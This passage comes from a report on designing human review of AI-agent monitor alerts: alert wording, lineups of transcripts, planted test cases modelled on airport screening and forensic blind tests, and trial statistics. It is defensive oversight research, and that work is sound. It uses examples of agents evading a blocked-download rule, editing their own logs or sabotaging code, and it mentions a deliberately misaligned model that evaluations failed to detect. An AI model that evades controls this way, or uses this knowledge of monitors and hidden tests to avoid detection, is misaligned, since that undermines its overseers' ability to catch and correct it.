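| Fixed action for each level | Untested | Meant to stop reviewers ignoring low levels |
| Separate harm and intent fields | Untested | Only harm scoring has results |
| Acts and rival explanations in place of a motive | Untested | The nearest evidence is from stock market commentary |

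### Would neutral wording slow people down?

One objection is that people will act on "agent tried to evade controls" but stop to think over a table of explanations, which could be disastrous during a real attack. The experiments with pilots give this some support. Pilots with graded alerts, which used "traffic traffic" for the milder level and "conflict conflict" for the full one, sometimes responded more slowly when they were busy. The students who ignored 33 of 34 "potentially too high" messages are further evidence for the objection. However, none of these experiments separated the effect of mild words from the effect of having more levels, and none involved motives.

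An alert can be urgent without mentioning motive. "Stop this run: the agent is deleting the only backup" is more urgent than the original headline and includes the action to take. Reviewers would probably also learn to discount the headline about evading controls if all 100 escalated cases carried it, because it would be wrong 84 times.

A company could test the two headlines by randomly giving each reviewer one of them, with the same harm field and evidence. It would have to plant some cases of misbehavior so that both groups saw enough of them. The company would then compare how long reviewers took to act and how many cases of misbehavior and innocent cases they escalated. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* already recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection.

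The trial would need about 310 independent responses to real cases in each group if response times have a standard deviation of about 10 minutes and the company wants to rule out a delay of two minutes. This assumes the usual 5% risk of wrongly declaring the neutral wording safe, and an 80% chance of showing that it is safe if it causes no delay. The company should analyse innocent cases separately, because any extra time on those may go into finding out that the agent did nothing wrong. If the neutral group were slower to stop real attacks, the company should first try making the harm field more prominent, since that would speed up the response without accusing the other 84 agents.

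## Comparison cases and hidden tests for reviewers

However well an alert is worded, a reviewer still has to judge the transcript. Reviewers usually see one strange run with nothing to compare it to, and they seldom find out whether they judged it correctly. A company could show them ordinary runs alongside the strange one and add unmarked cases with known answers to their queue.

### A lineup of transcripts

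The lineup, which hides a real chart among decoys, would need only small changes to work with transcripts. For the retried download, it might go like this:

1. Someone outside the review team strips the monitor's score, headline and comments from the flagged run.
2. Software finds nine ordinary runs by the same model, with a similar task, length and number of errors. All nine should include a download that a company rule blocked.
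3. A reviewer who hasn't seen the alert reads the ten runs in random order and says which one differs most from the rest, and how.
4. The reviewer then learns which run the monitor flagged, and estimates the probability of intent.

If nothing sets the flagged run apart, one reviewer has a 10% chance of picking it, and two independent reviewers have a 1% chance of both picking it. Real reviewers partly share an idea of what is strange, so 1% is too low. Even if each reviewer gets different comparison runs, the chance could be as high as 1 in 19, or about 5%, because two reviewers with identical ideas of what is strange would both pick the flagged run only if it were the strangest of all 19 runs.

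A bigger problem is that the monitor didn't choose the run at random, so the lineup has the same flaw as one that tests only the most striking panel on a dashboard. A correct pick shows that someone who hadn't seen the alert also noticed a difference, but the 10% and 1% figures no longer measure how surprising that is. A second lineup could place the run among nine others that the monitor also flagged and investigators later cleared, to test whether it stands out from the monitor's usual false alarms.

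The reviewer's description of how the chosen case differs from the others is more useful than the choice itself. "It wrote a script after the block, and the other nine stopped and asked" identifies a difference worth investigating, while "It's twice as long" means that the cases were poorly matched. Even the first answer shows only that something unusual happened. The agent may have received a vaguer error message than the other nine, in which case the script is weak evidence about whether it meant to break a rule.

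Matching can fail in less obvious ways. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI supervisors could stop other agents' mistakes. It matched failing and successful runs by task type and difficulty, but one model produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failing ones. A supervisor could have scored well just by recognising that model's style. The supervisors apparently didn't do this, since they intervened needlessly in 18% of their judgements of that model's successful runs, compared with 8% for other models' successful runs. A company would have the same problem if its nine ordinary runs came from a newer model than the flagged run did.

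Matching the comparison runs too closely to the flagged run also spoils the test. If the software selects only runs in which the agent wrote a script after a block, all ten contain the same behaviour and the flagged run no longer stands out. The same happens if knowing evasion is common, because ten agents that all break a rule on purpose look alike. A reviewer's failure to pick out the flagged run therefore does not show that the agent did nothing wrong.

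Research on visual search gives one reason to expect lineups to help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people said which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. With this question, people missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But the question makes people pick an item even when there is no target. When other researchers added a second step, asking whether the chosen item was a target, people again missed rare targets more often. A transcript lineup has the same two steps, so it might help reviewers find the strange run without making them any better at deciding what it means.

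Lineups also take a lot of reading. A team that reads 50 transcripts could complete only five full lineups a week, so lineups make most sense for cases where reviewers disagree or a wrong answer would do serious harm. No published study has tested them on AI transcripts.

### Fictitious weapons on real X-rays

Airports have long tested screeners with planted cases, because real threats rarely turn up at checkpoints. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals the test. In the European Union and the United States, screeners who find too few of these images have to retrain. The American pass mark is secret, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

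Screeners can reach a pass mark for weapons found by stopping more bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that the rate at which cabin baggage screeners raised an alarm when the software had projected nothing ranged from 0% to 19%. (A few of those alarms may have been real finds.) If two AI reviewers each catch 88% of planted harmful cases, but one raises false alarms on 1% of benign cases and the other on 19%, their d′ values are 3.5 and 2.05. Comparing hit rates alone would miss this large difference in skill.

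The test for checked baggage was better. Checked-baggage screeners don't see the passenger's actual bag, so the software could show them complete stored images. Each bag appeared both with and without a bomb, which gave a proper false-alarm rate. The scores were also more consistent. The correlation between hit rates on even and odd days was 0.70 over one month of the checked-baggage test, but only 0.33 over seven months of the cabin test. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that the cabin images were too easy, since almost everyone scored near the top, and that placing the weapons at random made their difficulty vary. A similar test for AI reviewers would use pairs of transcripts, one benign and one harmful, that are otherwise as similar as possible.

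Planted test cases can look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with projected weapons from their own airport. The screeners found 34% of them unrealistic, either because the weapon sat at an impossible angle or passed through another object, or because no terrorist would have put it there. One image, for example, had a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of projected weapons, but they would probably catch fewer real ones, because weapons in unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. A planted transcript can look fake in a similar way if the agent writes "I will now deceive the user" in the middle of a routine task.

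Planted cases can also improve performance. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for rare letters on a screen, and extra trials with known targets helped them find more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. But when people were looking for both T and O, and every planted target was a T, they got better at finding T but not O. If all of a company's planted cases involve blocked downloads, its reviewers may get better at those and still overlook an agent that edits its own log.

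Planted cases also change the base rate. Suppose a company adds 50 intentional and 150 benign cases to 1,000 real flags, 20 of which are intentional. The share of intentional cases in the queue rises from 2% to almost 6%. A reviewer who correctly learns the new rate will overestimate intent in real flags. The company should tell reviewers the rate among real flags, and correct for the planted cases when it scores the reviewers' probability estimates.

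A hidden-test programme also needs a complete record of its results. In the United States, GAO found that airports hadn't sent all their threat image projection scores to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. GAO also reported that the screening agency considered the pass rates unreliable in a separate programme, in which role players tested checkpoints.

### When staff suspect a test

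People may work differently when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories received both declared and disguised test samples. The laboratories made more errors of both kinds on the disguised samples, so an open test can make staff look better than they are.

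Hundl and colleagues' laboratory in Houston has hidden test cases in its normal work since 2015. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of them and recognized 51 as tests. The handwriting on some submission forms was too neat for a police officer, so the people preparing the tests began to write with their non-dominant hand. One examiner thought the fired bullets and casings looked "too clean". Another thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never handled that gun.

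The laboratory wanted to hear about unconvincing test cases, so it gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and charged $1 for a wrong guess. But the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An AI company would do better to collect the same information without a prize. After reviewers have given their judgement, the form could ask how likely they think the case was to be a test, and why. If they do much better on the cases they suspected, the planted cases are too easy to recognise.

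Such leaks do less damage when the planted cases include benign ones as well as harmful ones, because a reviewer who recognises a planted transcript still has to work out whether it is harmful. By contrast, a cabin baggage screener who notices that an image looks artificial already knows that it contains a weapon.

Houston's practical arrangements are also worth copying. A separate quality team prepares the cases and warns the police officer named on the request, so that the officer doesn't give the test away if an analyst calls with a question. At an AI company, the engineer named as the agent's user would need the same warning, and someone would have to intercept the escalation before anyone shut down a real system.

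### How many planted cases are enough

If a reviewer judges 150 benign cases and calls none of them intentional, the highest false-alarm rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%

One false alarm in 150 would raise that limit to about 3%. Even at a 2% rate, the 980 innocent flags in the running example would lead to about 20 false accusations, as many as there are real cases.

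"False alarm" here means saying that intent is more likely than not. The company should record escalation decisions separately, because the midpoint reviewer from the running example would rightly escalate about 24 of the 150 benign cases.

The results of a hidden test also have to include how often reviewers decline to decide. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 hidden cases in which examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches. Some items were deliberately hard, and the laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as correct when the marks are poor. If AI reviewers answered "can't tell" in 74% of 150 benign cases, only 39 firm answers would remain. Even if all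 39 were correct, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7%.

Collecting enough cases takes time. The Houston laboratory aims for hidden tests equal to 5% of its casework. At that rate, a team that reads 50 transcripts a week would plant two or three cases a week and need more than a year to reach 150 benign ones. If it planted ten a week, three quarters of them benign, it would have 150 benign and 50 harmful cases after 20 weeks. If the team then caught 44 of the 50 harmful cases, its true hit rate would likely be between about 76% and 95%.

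These figures would describe the whole team, since no single reviewer would have seen enough cases. The 150 cases should also be different transcripts, not 15 transcripts with ten people judging each one.

### Where the right answers come from

Each planted case needs an answer that doesn't depend on how the transcript reads. That answer can still be wrong, even in tests that use physical evidence. An analyst in Houston reported methamphetamine in a test sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality team had contaminated the sample while preparing it. When a reviewer disagrees with the expected answer, the company should check the answer as well as the reviewer.

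Researchers can train a model to misbehave and plant its transcripts among those that reviewers read. These transcripts can be convincing. Pistillo and colleagues mention a deliberately misaligned model, "Hacker-Opus", that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish from production models. But researchers who know how a model was trained know what it tends to do, not why it took a particular action. A model trained to sabotage code also writes honest code and makes honest mistakes, so labelling all its transcripts "intentional" would mislabel some of them.

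Pairs of nearly identical cases give more precise labels. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small models that ask needless questions. An agent gets the same instruction, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", in two versions of a workspace. Only the list of items differs, and software blocks the pair from running if anything else does. A question is needless in the first version, where the instruction can refer to only one item, and reasonable in the second, where it is ambiguous. People who judged the cases without seeing these labels agreed with them almost perfectly.

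Researchers can label what happened in an existing case by replaying the run from the middle. Canale and Soulis did this in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds and corrected stock records. Their software restores the exact state before a chosen step, substitutes a different action, and lets the same agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times, as a placebo. The difference in success rates is the effect of the new action. The placebo is needed because agents sometimes recover without help. When the software picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, 28% of the continuations succeeded, although every original run had failed.

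The study also shows how to count needless interventions. Five AI supervisors watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success, without knowing which was which. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, they could let it go ahead or replace it, but they could intervene only once per run. They intervened in nearly all of the failing runs. In the 25 successful runs, the most restrained supervisor intervened once and the least restrained eight times. (With so few runs, the true rate for the most restrained one could be as high as 18%.)

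In replays, the needless interventions made almost no difference to whether the agents succeeded, so a false alarm in that shop did little harm beyond the interruption. An AI company could run similar replays to estimate the harm its own false alarms do, instead of assuming it, as this report's examples have had to do.

One supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best at repairing runs when told that they had failed, raising the success rate by 45 points. When it had to decide during the run, without that information, the gain was only 31 points. Human reviewers may show the same gap, so a company shouldn't assume that someone who explains past incidents well will also notice new ones. Planted cases should give no hint that something went wrong.

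These supervisors were AI models, the agents made honest mistakes, and the labels record whether a task failed. To get closer to intent in the retried download, a company could extend the earlier test of a plainer error message by replaying the run ten times with the original message and ten times with the plainer one. The reruns with the original message act as a placebo, because they show how often the script appears when the message hasn't changed. This requires software that can restore the system exactly, which is often impossible if the agent has changed live data or contacted outside services.

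Later investigation can use evidence that reviewers never see. But it is slow, and companies mostly investigate cases that someone has already found suspicious. Its conclusions can also change, as Anthropic's did between July and September. Each label from an investigation should therefore include a date and a confidence level, and the company should rescore its reviewers when a label changes.

Intent remains the hardest label to assign because the same behaviour can have different internal causes. In four of the five model families that Zavattari and colleagues studied, the model's internal activity showed that it had correctly registered the request as clear, but it still asked a question. Altering that activity didn't change what the model did. In the fifth family, needless questions coincided with a different internal reading of the request. The transcripts would look much the same in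 both situations. So even proof that an agent had registered a rule wouldn't show that this knowledge influenced its decision to break the rule.

To test how reviewers judge intent, a company could plant only cases where at least two methods, such as a replay and an independent investigation, agree on the answer. This makes the answers more reliable but the test easier, because it leaves out borderline cases. Reviewers' scores would then be an upper limit on their accuracy with real flags.

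### A trial of wording and comparison

A single trial could test two of the proposals, neutral wording and comparison runs. Half of the alerts would describe the act ("Agent used a script after a blocked download") and half would suggest a motive ("Agent tried to evade the download rule"). Within each group, half would show the flagged run alone and half would show it in a lineup with nine ordinary runs. All four conditions would include the same evidence and the same information about harm.

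Forty reviewers would each judge 80 cases, 20 of them intentional and 60 benign. The cases would be split into four sets with the same mix, and each reviewer would see each set in a different condition, so nobody would read the same case twice. Some benign cases should contain suspicious phrases, and some intentional ones should look routine. Reviewers should be told that a quarter of the cases are intentional, because otherwise a wrong guess about the base rate could look like a tendency to over-read intent. In the lineup conditions, they would pick the odd run before seeing the alert.

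For each case, reviewers state a probability of intent and decide whether to escalate, while software records the time they take. Their decisions are used to calculate d′ and the criterion, c, and their probabilities show how well calibrated they are. The average probability should be 25%. An average of 40% would mean that reviewers overestimate the probability of intent by 15 percentage points on average.

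If d′ is about 2, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.35 in d′, or 0.17 in c, between the two wordings or the two displays. Detecting whether wording matters more in one display than in the other would take a difference about twice as large. These estimates treat all 3,200 judgements as independent, which they aren't because many people judge each case, so a real trial should use more cases if possible. Each reviewer would see 440 runs, which would take nearly 15 hours at two minutes each, so the trial would have to use short extracts.

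The company should write down beforehand which results would count against the design.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The motive wording doesn't raise stated probabilities for benign cases | Rewriting headlines solves a problem that reviewers don't have |
| Neutral wording raises c without improving d′ or calibration | Reviewers have only become more reluctant to escalate, and will miss more real cases |
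| The lineup doesn't improve d′ | The extra reading is wasted, even if reviewers feel more confident |
| The lineup raises stated probabilities for benign but unusual runs | Reviewers are mistaking a difference for intent |
| The lineup lowers the hit rate when the ordinary runs break the same rule | Common misconduct has started to look normal |
| Either change makes reviewers much slower | It may suit review after a run has ended, but not live alerts |

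A lineup that improves d′ would also have to beat a simpler use of the same time, such as having a second person read the flagged run alone. If a change passes, the company should try it next in the normal queue with hidden cases, because people in a trial know they are being tested and see far more intentional cases than they would at work.
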